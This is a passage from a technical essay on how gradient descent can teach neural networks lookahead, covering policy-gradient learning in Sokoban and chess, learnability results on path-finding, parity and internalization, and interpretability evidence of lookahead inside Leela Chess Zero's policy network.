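The average return here is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.46.

| Move | Probability | Average return | Advantage | Expected push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.04 | +0.028 |
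| Capture | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.06 | −0.015 |
| Sacrifice | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.26 | −0.013 |

Training on reward alone at first makes the sacrifice less probable, even though it is the right move. In 100 games from this position, the network plays the sacrifice about five times and wins one of them. That win produces a strong push in favor of the sacrifice, but the four losses outweigh it. Under search distillation, the same move got a push of +0.825 because the search had found the follow-up itself. The two results have opposite signs, though their sizes aren't directly comparable because they depend on the scale of the rewards.

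The sign changes once the sacrifice's return exceeds the average return. If q is the probability of finding the follow-up, this requires q > 0.45 + 0.05q, so q must be above about 47%. As the quiet move becomes more likely and the capture less likely, the threshold rises toward 50%.

DRC's training includes an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, a small reward for keeping the move probabilities spread out. In the example, it would add about 0.001 to the sacrifice's push, less than a tenth of what would cancel the loss.

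A low probability also slows learning after a move has become the best one. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and separate logits for every position, the policy's shortfall after t updates in a one-decision problem is at most 1 / (c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best move has during training. If c is 1% instead of 10%, the bound takes 100 times as many updates to reach the same value. In one of their examples, three moves earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training is fast if the best move starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, but there is a long delay if those probabilities are swapped. The policy then comes to favor the second-best move first, which leaves the best move with a small probability and only a small advantage.

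With many decisions in a row, the worst case is far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which the number of updates is at least

(1/η) · |S|^(2^Ω(1/(1−γ)))

where η is the step size, |S| the number of states, and Ω means "at least proportional to". The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly how many moves ahead still count, which is 33 for DRC. The bound holds even with exact gradients and a favorable start. It applies to specially built problems and to plain policy gradients without an entropy bonus, so it doesn't predict failure in Sokoban. But it does rule out the general argument that reward will lead to the right policy in reasonable time because the right policy earns the most.

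### Learning from the end backward

The sacrifice's probability can still recover, because the network can learn the follow-up first. After the sacrifice, the reward is one move away. The follow-up returns 1 and the average return is 0.2, so from the start the expected push on the follow-up's logit is positive: 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.16.

The network must reach the position after the sacrifice to learn from it, and it does so less often as the sacrifice becomes less probable. If that position offers two moves, each position has its own logits, and every update equals its expected value, the network learns the follow-up just fast enough for the sacrifice to recover. When the network finds the follow-up nearly half the time, the probability of the sacrifice has fallen from 5% to a little under 1%, and it starts to rise some time later. In real games, where updates are noisy, an unlucky series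 of results could delay that rise much further.

A neural network has an advantage over this calculation because it uses the same weights for every position. It can learn the follow-up from other games in which a similar attack arose without a sacrifice. When it reaches the position after the sacrifice, it may already play it well.

Bootstrapping passes the improvement on to earlier moves. Once the estimated value of the position after the sacrifice rises from, say, 0.2 to 0.8, the sacrifice gets a return close to 0.8 even if the network later loses the game through a random move. The sacrifice becomes more likely, the value of the position before it rises, and the same can happen one move earlier.

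In Sokoban, this process would begin with the last push, which earns 11 points at once. Positions one push from the end would get high values first, followed by positions from which the network reliably reaches them. Twenty moves before the end, the 11 points are still worth about 6. Levels whose boxes start close to their targets let the network practice these endings early in training, when it could complete a long level only by luck.

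In one experiment that fits this account, Guez and colleagues trained DRC repeatedly on 1,000 levels instead of 900,000. The network solved a smaller share even of its training levels, although a smaller training set is easier to fit in ordinary supervised learning. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels prepares the network for harder ones. They add that a network can memorize a level only after solving it. The experiment shows that repeating a small set of levels can't replace training on a more varied set, but it doesn't establish that the network learned late moves first.

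Planning also appeared early in the retrained networks. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how many more levels their network solved when it had to wait several moves before acting. Most of this benefit emerged within the first 70 million of two billion training moves, and Bush and colleagues found that internal plans largely formed within 50 million. Reward alone therefore produced some planning in Sokoban without exceptionally long training.

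### What Sokoban contributes

Sokoban rewards progress before the level is complete. A network that has never solved a level can still learn to put a box on a target and then build on that skill. But the same reward can favor the wrong move. In the two-room level described earlier, the fatal push into the doorway earns a point immediately. Suppose the correct order takes 20 moves and puts the first box on its target at move 12. Its discounted return is then about 6.9. If a failed attempt earns nothing, and ignoring the small penalty for moves, the correct order is better than the fatal push once the network can complete it about 15% of the time. This threshold is much lower than the 47% in the chess example because the reward for completing the level is large.

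A trained network can still fall into this trap. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a similar layout, in which putting a box on the nearest target blocks a corridor. Their trained DRC solved none of them unless forced to wait before its first move.

The graded difficulty of the levels helps too, though the evidence is mixed. DRC(3,3) reached 91.5% on medium levels after training on medium levels alone, so it didn't need the easy set. But those levels still vary in difficulty, and the network received a separate reward for each box. Separating the two effects would require an experiment with only the completion reward.

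Sokoban is also deterministic, and it has no opponent whose play changes during training. Whether a follow-up succeeds depends only on the network's own later moves, so differences in return between two attempts come from the policy and not from chance. In chess self-play, a sacrifice that worked earlier in training may fail later because the opponent, a newer copy of the same network, has learned the defense.

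The rules are also local, which suits DRC's convolutional design. A push moves a box one square wherever it happens on the board, and a convolution applies the same local computation at every square. *Thinker* (2023), which compares several planning agents in Sokoban, says that DRC's large lead is probably due to this kind of fit with the game. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that some of the trained convolutions encode the change of position that each move causes.

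DRC has also done well in other games. In Boxworld, where the player must open boxes in the right order with keys that work only once, it solved about 80% of levels after 200 million moves, while the best ResNet solved about 50%. It also matched or beat the best published scores in three of five Atari games. But most of these games have clear rewards and take place on a small two-dimensional board or screen. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

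## What makes a lookahead computation learnable by gradient descent

Reward alone can teach a network some planning, at least where easy levels let it learn the endings first. Copying a search might still be easier, if the search target gives the better move, gives credit for partial success, and stays a little ahead of what the network can already do.

### The argument for copying a search

Under search distillation, the network can learn a sacrifice without first finding the follow-up itself. Anthony and colleagues explain that standard deep reinforcement learning relies on the network both to discover plans and to generalize them, while their method leaves discovery to the tree search. This assumes that the training target gives the better move, which is mostly true for Leela, whose training search rarely missed the solution in Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles.

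In the knight puzzle, a network may have learned only that the pawn's capture on g6 opens the h-file, without connecting this to the mate. If that raises the probability of the knight move from 2% to 4%, the distillation loss falls, because the target puts most of its weight on that move. When training on reward alone, the same change increases the expected reward only if the network then plays the rook move. In the three-move example, this dependence on the follow-up reversed the direction of the update.

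The third premise depends on the training loop, in which a better network leads to better targets. According to Anthony and colleagues, the loop's speed depends on the gap between the network and the search, which limits how much the network can gain in a round, and on how much of that gap the network closes. After their Hex network had caught up with the plain search, they used its probabilities to guide a new search, which won 97% of its games against the old one and so provided a harder target.

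Suppose a network evaluates a position correctly whenever a forced win is at most four moves away, and the search reliably looks three moves deep. The search can find the right move when the win is seven moves away. Once the network has learned those positions, the next search can do so from ten moves away. These numbers are invented, and real searches are much less regular. When training on reward alone, bootstrapping also passes values backward, but only along moves that the network actually played.

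Hubinger and colleagues point out that local training improves each part of a network given the parts that already exist, so parts with few dependencies tend to develop first. A curriculum in which each new target needs just one more part may therefore let gradient descent assemble a computation that it could never find all at once.

### When the answer is the only label

The target names the better move but leaves out the computation behind it. Research on path-finding suggests that this can matter a great deal.

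*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task that isolates the difficulty. Several paths of equal length lead from a central node, and the goal lies at the end of one. The network reads the connections in random order and has to give the route from the center to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because after it there is only one way to continue. To get the first step right, the network can start at the goal and trace the path back, one connection at a time.

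If the label gives only the first step, partial skill earns nothing. A network that traces back three connections out of five ends up somewhere in the middle of the path and still has to guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan turn this into a lower bound. Suppose the right computation chains together l operations, each chosen from a set C of candidates, and one wrong choice scrambles the answer. Then only the correct combination does better than chance, and finding it takes time of order

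|C|^l

With ten candidates and five operations, there are 100,000 combinations to try.

This weakens the premise about partial success. Visit counts distinguish a slightly inferior move from a blunder, but they don't measure how much of the right computation a network has learned. In the path task, a perfect search would put all its visits on one first step, and a network with most of the right computation would have the same loss as a network with none of it. In chess, partly learned lookahead can still reduce the loss because it often overlaps with a useful heuristic, as with the open h-file. But training may then produce a better heuristic instead of lookahead.

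Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how deep a strategy gradient descent can discover on this task. They trained each network on graphs of a single depth, with the correct first step as the only label. A small transformer trained from scratch discovered strategies of up to three internal steps, and adding layers or attention heads did not raise this to four. The much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven.

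The fine-tuned models were limited by learning, since they could carry out longer computations than they could learn directly. Models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could handle up to eight, though less reliably. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate nodes, the models solved problems with twenty steps after only twenty updates.

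Including easy examples in training can also make deep computations learnable. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and others in which small transformers learned computations of at least 15 internal steps from a mixture of shallow and deep problems. A network that can trace three connections only has to repeat the operation once more to trace four. A network trained only on deep problems has no shorter computation to build on.

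Another remedy is a label that contains more of the path. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to output the route in reverse, starting at the goal, even small ones trained from scratch learned the task, because each node could be found from the previous one with a single lookup. Networks trained on the usual order failed because they were given the true earlier nodes during training and could predict each later node by copying the next connection. That left only the first step to train them to trace the path, and their accuracy on that step stayed at chance even after they had fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly.

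Hiding the earlier nodes removed this shortcut and worked on some of the easier graphs, where the network learned the nodes nearest the goal first. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports reliable success with an objective that doesn't tie the network to one order of prediction. MuZero's loss has something in common with these remedies because it covers the next five moves, whereas Leela's covers only the current position.

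A more direct approach is to train on the search itself. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this for mazes and Sokoban in *Beyond A\**. They trained some transformers to output only an optimal plan, and others to write out a run of A\*, a classical search algorithm, before giving the plan. The run listed each position the algorithm considered, with its estimated costs, which made the training sequences ten to a hundred times longer. The transformers trained on these runs still found optimal plans more often than plan-only models that were five to ten times larger and had ten times as many training examples.

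Lehnert and colleagues note that AlphaZero and MuZero use only the output of their search, not the steps that produced it. Leela does the same. But the transformers trained on A* write out a search whenever they solve a problem, so their success doesn't show that a network can do the search in a single pass.

### Learning the steps and then removing them

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a network can learn to perform written steps internally. They define internalization as changing a system's weights so that it does in few steps what it first did in many.

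One task works like a clock with n hours. On a seven-hour clock that starts at 3, the inputs 5, 6 and 2 move the hand to 1, then 0, then 2. The network reads 15 to 25 inputs and has to give the hand's final position.

Networks failed when trained on the final position alone. They succeeded when trained to write down every intermediate position, but then needed a separate pass for each one. A third method started with all the written steps and removed them from the training examples one by one, earliest first. This often produced a network that gave the right answer without writing any steps. Tsilivis and colleagues ran each configuration with 30 random seeds, and almost every run with step removal ended with accuracy either near perfect or near chance.

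The successful networks had the same architecture as those that failed, and the final task was the same. A single pass was therefore enough to perform the computation, and the other networks failed because of how they were trained. This is direct evidence that gradient descent can fail to find a computation that the network is able to perform, although the task is much simpler than chess.

In the experiments, four layers were often enough for a network to internalize 25 steps, and in some cases one layer was. With the total number of weights held roughly constant, wider networks internalized the task more often than deeper ones, and networks with 25 layers did poorly. Tsilivis and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the network spreads the steps across its width and computes them in parallel, rather than in order, layer by layer.

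The number of hours on the clock also mattered, with clocks of 11 or 13 hours harder to internalize than clocks of 14, 15 or 16. A 15-hour clock is equivalent to a three-hour clock and a five-hour clock running side by side. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that clocks with a prime number of hours are harder because they cannot be split this way. If they are right, how well a network can internalize a search may depend on how much of it the network can do in parallel. In chess, a network could examine several replies at once, but each reply still depends on the move before it.

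Internalization also made the networks generalize less well. Tsilivis and colleagues tested them on inputs whose totals were distributed differently from those in training. Networks that wrote out their steps performed well, but accuracy fell as training removed more of the steps, and many networks that were near perfect on the training distribution did badly on the new inputs. They had apparently learned shortcuts that fit the training distribution. A network that has internalized a tree search could have the same weakness, which is a reason to test for lookahead on unusual positions.

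### The parity theorem

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that internalization can work, using the parity problem. The network reads d random bits and must output whether an odd number of ones occurs among k of them, without being told which k. Parity also decides who wins at Nim. A network that has found all but one of the relevant bits is still right only half the time, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no indication of which bits matter.

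The intermediate steps are running parities: the first relevant bit, then the parity of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. The first phase of training includes all of them, and the network learns to compute each from the previous one and one new bit. The second phase removes the first running parity, so the network has to output the parity of two bits directly. It can already output the first bit, so it only needs to add one more. Each later phase removes another step and adds another bit, until the network computes the whole parity in one pass.

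The theorem guarantees that the final network is, with high probability, right on every possible input, and that training time grows only polynomially with d. The number of examples needed in each phase grows roughly as d³.

However, Tsilivis and colleagues greatly simplified the problem. Their network has a single attention layer, in which attention depends only on a bit's position. A fixed component converts even numbers to 0 and odd numbers to 1, so training only has to find which bits to add. The procedure also rounds the weights to whole numbers after each phase, although the experiments worked without this. The fixed component is probably the most important simplification. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that it explains why the theorem gives perfect accuracy on all inputs, while the clock networks, which also had to learn the conversion, did badly on unfamiliar ones.

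### Whether successive targets can replace the steps

Search distillation has no stage with written steps, because visit counts don't contain any. The target for a single position is the kind of label that failed in the clock experiments. These results therefore apply to Leela only if the sequence of targets over training plays the same role as written steps. This is an inference, and Tsilivis and colleagues did not test it on a game.

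The parity proof gives some reason to think that gradient descent can learn lookahead in stages. In each phase of training, the target requires one more operation than the network can already perform. Search targets could have the same effect in chess. A network that recognizes mate in one gives high values to positions where it is available, and a shallow search can use those values to find moves that force such a position. The network then trains on targets for mate in two when it can already do most of the computation they require.

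The best support comes from work on learning from a teacher that is still in training. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to compute the parity of six bits in a 100-bit input. The labels were the outputs of a network 500 times as wide, with no intermediate steps. The small network learned quickly when the labels came from a series of snapshots taken during the large network's training, and much more slowly when they came only from the finished network.

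While the large network was still learning, its mistakes were informative. Its outputs correlated with the individual bits that mattered, so the small network could identify those bits one at a time. The correlations faded once the large network had mastered the task. In a simplified setting, Panigrahi and colleagues proved that two well-chosen snapshots reduce the number of examples needed for an error of ε to about

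2^k · d² / ε² + k³

Learning from the correct answers alone takes at least about d^(k−1) examples, which is ten billion for d = 100 bits and k = 6. The largest term in the other expression is 640,000 / ε², which is 64 million for an error of ε = 0.1. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the difference in scale is meaningful.

Training on a sequence of answers can therefore make a computation learnable when the final answers alone can't do so within a practical amount of training. Panigrahi and colleagues made the labels almost all-or-nothing, so the benefit didn't come from graded probabilities. A better teacher can also provide worse targets. This suggests that a network might learn lookahead more easily from the whole history of Leela's searches than from a larger number of the latest and strongest ones. One could test this by training two networks of the same design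 on the two sets of targets and comparing their internal computations.

The comparison with Leela is imperfect, though. The large network learned parity by itself, which its extra width made feasible. Leela's targets come from its own network plus a search, so no larger network goes through the difficult stage first. When Panigrahi and colleagues used only one intermediate snapshot, it helped if they took it after 10.2 million steps, in the middle of the large network's sudden improvement, but not after 9.7 or 10.8 million. Leela's search produces new targets throughout training, so it is less likely to skip a useful stage. But it isn't known whether those targets contain information about the parts of a lookahead computation, as the snapshots did about the relevant bits.

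The targets may also become too hard too quickly. A search of several hundred simulations can follow a forcing line much further than the network can, and predicting the label for that position then resembles solving the deep problems on which Xu and colleagues' models never did better than guessing. But other positions in the same batch may contain shorter versions of the same idea. Tsilivis and colleagues found that they could replace their gradual schedule with a single mixture of examples containing few, many or no written steps, as long as each example indicated how long the answer should be. Mixing easy and hard examples may matter more than the order in which they appear.

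### Planning from rewarded answers

If easy examples are much of what makes lookahead learnable, reward-only training can benefit from them too. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simple case in which the network sees two separate chains of n nodes each and a starting node, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting node. It may write down nodes along the way, but the reward depends only on its final answer.

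Proofs about a one-layer transformer show that whether it learns to follow a chain forward depends on how far from the end its training examples start. If enough examples start within a few nodes of the end, the network learns to do this in time that grows about as n², and it also succeeds on chains longer than those it trained on. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network's behavior barely changes, even after training for a time exponential in n.

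Experiments on arithmetic puzzles with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, followed the same pattern. Trained only on puzzles of complexity 15, the model solved 52.9% of new ones. Trained on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. When the mixture stopped at 10, it still solved 91.6%, although the test puzzles were harder than any it had trained on.

In all this work the model wrote out its steps, and the proof assumes a slight initial preference for moving forward, so these results don't establish that reward can teach internal lookahead. They are consistent with what happened in Sokoban, though, where some boxes start close to their targets. Chess also contains easy examples, since every decisive game passes through positions close to its end. Training on reward alone can therefore provide a curriculum too. The advantage of search distillation is that the search can create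 suitable targets in positions where the network's own play would rarely succeed.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve arbitrarily long chains in one pass, whatever training signal is used. Some lines of play are presumably too long for a single pass as well.

Other theoretical work directly compares supervised training with reward, and at first seems to favor reward. *ALPINE* (2024) found that transformers trained to predict paths through a fixed network of nodes learned which nodes are directly connected and, to a limited extent, which nodes can reach which others. But they failed to combine these relationships. If the training data contain a path from A to C and another from C to E, but none from A to E, the model may fail to infer that A leads to E through C.

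Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, explain this with a count. They assume that the model's prediction depends only on the current node and the destination. At the optimum, supervised training then reproduces how often each next node followed that pair in the data:

p(next | destination, current) = N(destination, current, next) / N(destination, current)

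If a pair never occurred, the loss places no constraint on the prediction.

Training on reward did better in Wang and colleagues' experiments because exploration keeps adding new paths to the data. The form of the loss does not explain the result. They prove that, when a correct path earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the policy-gradient loss is the same as a supervised loss on the correct paths the model has just produced. The advantage from exploration can shrink because the model's outputs become less varied as training continues, even after it solves every training problem.

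Leela's training is supervised in form, but it also has this advantage because the engine keeps playing new games. The criticism applies more to a network trained on a fixed archive of positions. Even then, the comparison is limited, because these models memorize a single map, while a chess network has to evaluate positions it has never seen.

### When a program already searches

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network may have little need to search for itself when it supplies only the objective and a search program does the optimizing.

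Their formula for the payoff of internal search shows what this objection assumes. If the outer search contributes s bits of optimization in each situation, the total becomes

(P − f(x)) / N + x + s

Since s doesn't depend on x, the best amount of internal search stays the same. The objection holds only if the two searches overlap, so that a bit from one makes a bit from the other less valuable. This is plausible if only the engine's final move counts, because a program that would find the rook move anyway gains little from a network that has already found it.

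But Leela's policy loss scores the network's own single pass, not the engine's final move. The outer search therefore sets a higher standard for the network, and the stronger the search, the more the network has to learn to match it. Search also raises the standard for the value head, because both sides searched in the games that supply its labels. If White wins from the knight puzzle, the value head has a lower loss when it rates the position as winning, which it can't do by counting pieces.

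For this reason, Tsilivis and colleagues treat AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, as an example of internalization. Training does push the network to absorb the search, but their definition requires only the same outputs in less time, so it leaves open what the network absorbs.

They also count Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 as internalization. It scored a position with a weighted sum of board features and adjusted the weights to match the scores it got by searching ahead. A weighted sum can't follow a line of play, so the evaluation function absorbed some of the results of the search, but all the searching remained outside it. Leela's network can compute far more than a weighted sum, but its loss would also fall if it merely became a much better version of Samuel's function.

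The objection still has some force because an engine runs its network hundreds of times per move, which gives its developers a reason to keep each pass short. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure on running time to favor heuristics prepared during training over search at the moment of decision. They expect memory to favor search, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. DRC, the reward-trained network, carries its memory from move to move, whereas Leela's network starts each position with no stored computation, so DRC's design is more favorable to internal search in this respect.

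## Lookahead found inside Leela's policy network

Any lookahead in Leela's network has to happen in a single pass through its 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues looked for it in those layers, starting with how the network stores the board.

The network is a transformer that stores 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For each square, a head computes 64 weights, one for each square on the board, and brings in information from those squares in proportion to the weights. One head's weights form a table of 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the network computes each move's logit using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

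Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves on their squares too. They count each side's turn as one move, so in the knight puzzle the rook's mate on h4 is the third move. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it stores for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

### Hard puzzles and altered positions

Heuristics are enough in many chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where heuristics probably fail. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Using a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 weights, they dropped every puzzle in which it gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in that line. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so that the line was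 close to forced.

The full network had to give each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%. Researchers know which line to look for only if the network solves the puzzle, since a network that fails could be following any of many wrong lines. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original collection, passed all the filters.

Because the puzzles were selected this way, the results can show that lookahead helps the network solve some hard puzzles, but not how often it looks ahead in a normal game. In the discussion under his post, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. The filters also left a higher proportion of sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there.

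The main experiment used activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle, but replaced the numbers it computed at one square in one layer with those it computed there for a slightly different position. If the network then gave the right move a much lower probability, the original numbers contained information it needed.

The altered position has to spoil the right move for a subtle reason. An extra black pawn attacking g6 would spoil the knight move, but a simple heuristic could detect that. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept those that brought Leela's probability for the right move below 10% while barely changing the weak network's rating of it. From these, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. Patching therefore mostly measures whatever lets Leela solve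 puzzles that the weak network can't.

### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. They also patched each of the 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, and took the largest effect in each puzzle. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

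The order of the effects was also suggestive. In early layers, the altered square mattered most because it is the only difference in the input. The third move's target became important in the middle layers. In late layers, the first move's target mattered most because the network reads its output from that square.

The second move's square had no comparable effect, which is odd if the network follows a line one move at a time. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because removing information about the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

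One attention head, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), moves information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the entry that carries this information is the largest in the head's attention pattern. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

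Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they cut the connections leading out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that lands there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so the network could still represent the move. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Making the same cut in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

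This experiment supports lookahead more directly than patching alone. A network that had memorized the knight puzzle's pattern would also need to store information about h4. But here the network appears to compute a piece's effects from the square it will later move to, using heads that follow that piece's moves all over the board.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that tries to read a given fact from the network's internal numbers. Given the first move's target square t₁, it scores every square y as a possible target for the third move:

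score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

Here h_y is the list of 768 numbers stored for square y, and U and V are trained matrices that reduce each list to 32 numbers. The probe was trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the rest. After layer 12, it picked the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself. A probe can't show that the network uses the information it finds, but the patching and cutting experiments test this.

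These effects are all weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single entry in L12H12 even matters less than the other 4,095 combined. The head may therefore be partly specialized for sacrifices that the opponent accepts. In the published version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues add that the results also hold for the value output, which they attribute to the layers it shares with the policy.

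### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz extended these experiments to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight puzzle has the code 112 because its first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 is the most important head in 112 puzzles, but no single head stands out in 123 puzzles.

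In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's target square also affected the choice of the first move. The effect was strongest in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent replies on the player's square twice in a row. It was barely noticeable in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. A probe for the seventh move, the player's fourth, had low accuracy but did better than one on an untrained network. Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit.

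The attention head L12H12 seems to respond to the same pattern at different depths. It carries information back when the opponent replies on the square the player just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere, whether this happens on moves one to three or three to five. This supports the lookahead interpretation, since a network that stored each combination separately would not need to reuse a mechanism later in the line. But L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in the rest. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

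Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one line. Each of the 609 test positions had two good three-move lines, and the network gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. When both lines had the pattern that head L12H12 responds to, the head carried information back within each line separately.

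The network seems to represent the futures of two candidate moves in the same forward pass, with each future supporting its own first move. Internal search requires this, among other things, but the comparison between the lines could be very simple. The move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises the other's. A network that judged each first move independently, with a little lookahead for each, would produce the same result. And because both lines were good, the test doesn't show whether the network can follow a tempting line, find that it fails, and switch to another.

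### The case against learned search

The LessWrong user p.b., who had raised the pattern-matching objection under Jenner's post, tested it in September 2024 in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The test compares the network's choice of move with its value output, which estimates the probability of winning. If the network picks a mating move because it has calculated the mate, that estimate should be high. If it has only recognized a pattern, the estimate may not be high even when it picks the right move.

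The positions came from a German collection of composed chess problems. Composers usually try to make the solution hard to guess, and the positions differ from those in ordinary games, so a network that relied on familiar patterns should do poorly on them. Of 193,704 problems, 54,424 used normal rules and had solutions that Stockfish confirmed. Many of these had several winning moves, and the task was to find the fastest mate, which Leela isn't trained to do. Removing those left 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, including 1,274 mates in fewer than ten moves.

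Leela's first choice was right in slightly more than half of the mate problems. It solved long mates more often than short ones, although longer mates are harder for people and for programs that search. Its estimated probability of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% on those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to nearly zero even if the network had chosen the winning move.

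According to the post, calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles, though the network may combine a lot of pattern recognition with occasional lookahead.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard. The network might have found many of the first moves because they looked natural, without computing why they worked. The paper's filter removed puzzles that the weak network could also solve, in order to exclude such cases. Jenner predicted that the weak network would give the composed problems' solutions a fair amount of probability, that Leela would be less confident about them, and that it would often get later moves wrong. The post's author had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected puzzles that networks are bad at. No one tested Jenner's predictions during the exchange.

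Later measurements by Sandmann and colleagues help interpret the 40%. The value output gave an average winning probability of 63.0% on 23,601 puzzles that passed Jenner and colleagues' filters, and 21.6% on the 8,648 puzzles that an inner layer solves but the final output gets wrong. The gap between success and failure is much larger on these puzzles than on the composed problems.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked the value output against the Bellman equation, which relates a position's value to the values of the positions that can follow it:

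V(s) = Σ_m π(m | s) · V(s → m)

Here π(m | s) is the probability that the policy gives to move m, and V(s → m) is the value after that move. On the puzzles the network answered wrongly, the right side gave a winning probability of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value output therefore reflects how the network's own policy would play the position, including the probability it gives to weaker moves. Suppose the policy's first choice is a mating move with a probability of 45%, the value output rates the position after it at 90%, and every other move loses. The equation then gives a winning probability of about 40%, even though the first choice is right.

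An average of 40% therefore fits Jenner's prediction that Leela would be less confident on the composed problems. But it still suggests that Leela doesn't calculate reliably on them, because a network that had worked out a forced mate should give the move a probability above 45%.

The evidence still supports lookahead along a single line of play, in tactical puzzles of the kind Jenner and colleagues selected. The post doesn't explain why cutting one connection from the third move to the first does so much damage. Search over several lines has much weaker support, mainly from Cruz's 609 positions. There is no good evidence that lookahead explains most of Leela's playing strength, and Jenner didn't claim it does. In the same exchange, Jenner expected most of the network's weights to store knowledge and patterns, and thought it plausible that lookahead contributes only a small part of Leela's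 strength.

### Right answers lost in the last layers

Sandmann and colleagues found that the network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. They used the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and sends the result to the policy output. This gives move probabilities for every layer.

These partial networks played a tournament. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the rating was 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. Most of the late improvement comes around or after layer 12, where L12H12 carries information back from future moves. The early layers may contain more than these ratings suggest, because the policy output was trained to read only the last layer.

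In 87.3% of the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The network replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of them. Almost half end in checkmate, and in about half of those the player needs only two moves to deliver it.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found a similar pattern. The third move's target was again unusually important, and a probe could read it up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They then selected 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching detected lookahead and the right move was still the first choice just before the last layer. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 displaced the right move in 29.9% of them, compared with only 5.8% for cutting the head's strongest other connection. So in a good share of these puzzles, the inner layers had the right answer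 because of lookahead.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranks the right move first after the last layer's attention step, then loses it in the one computation left before the output.

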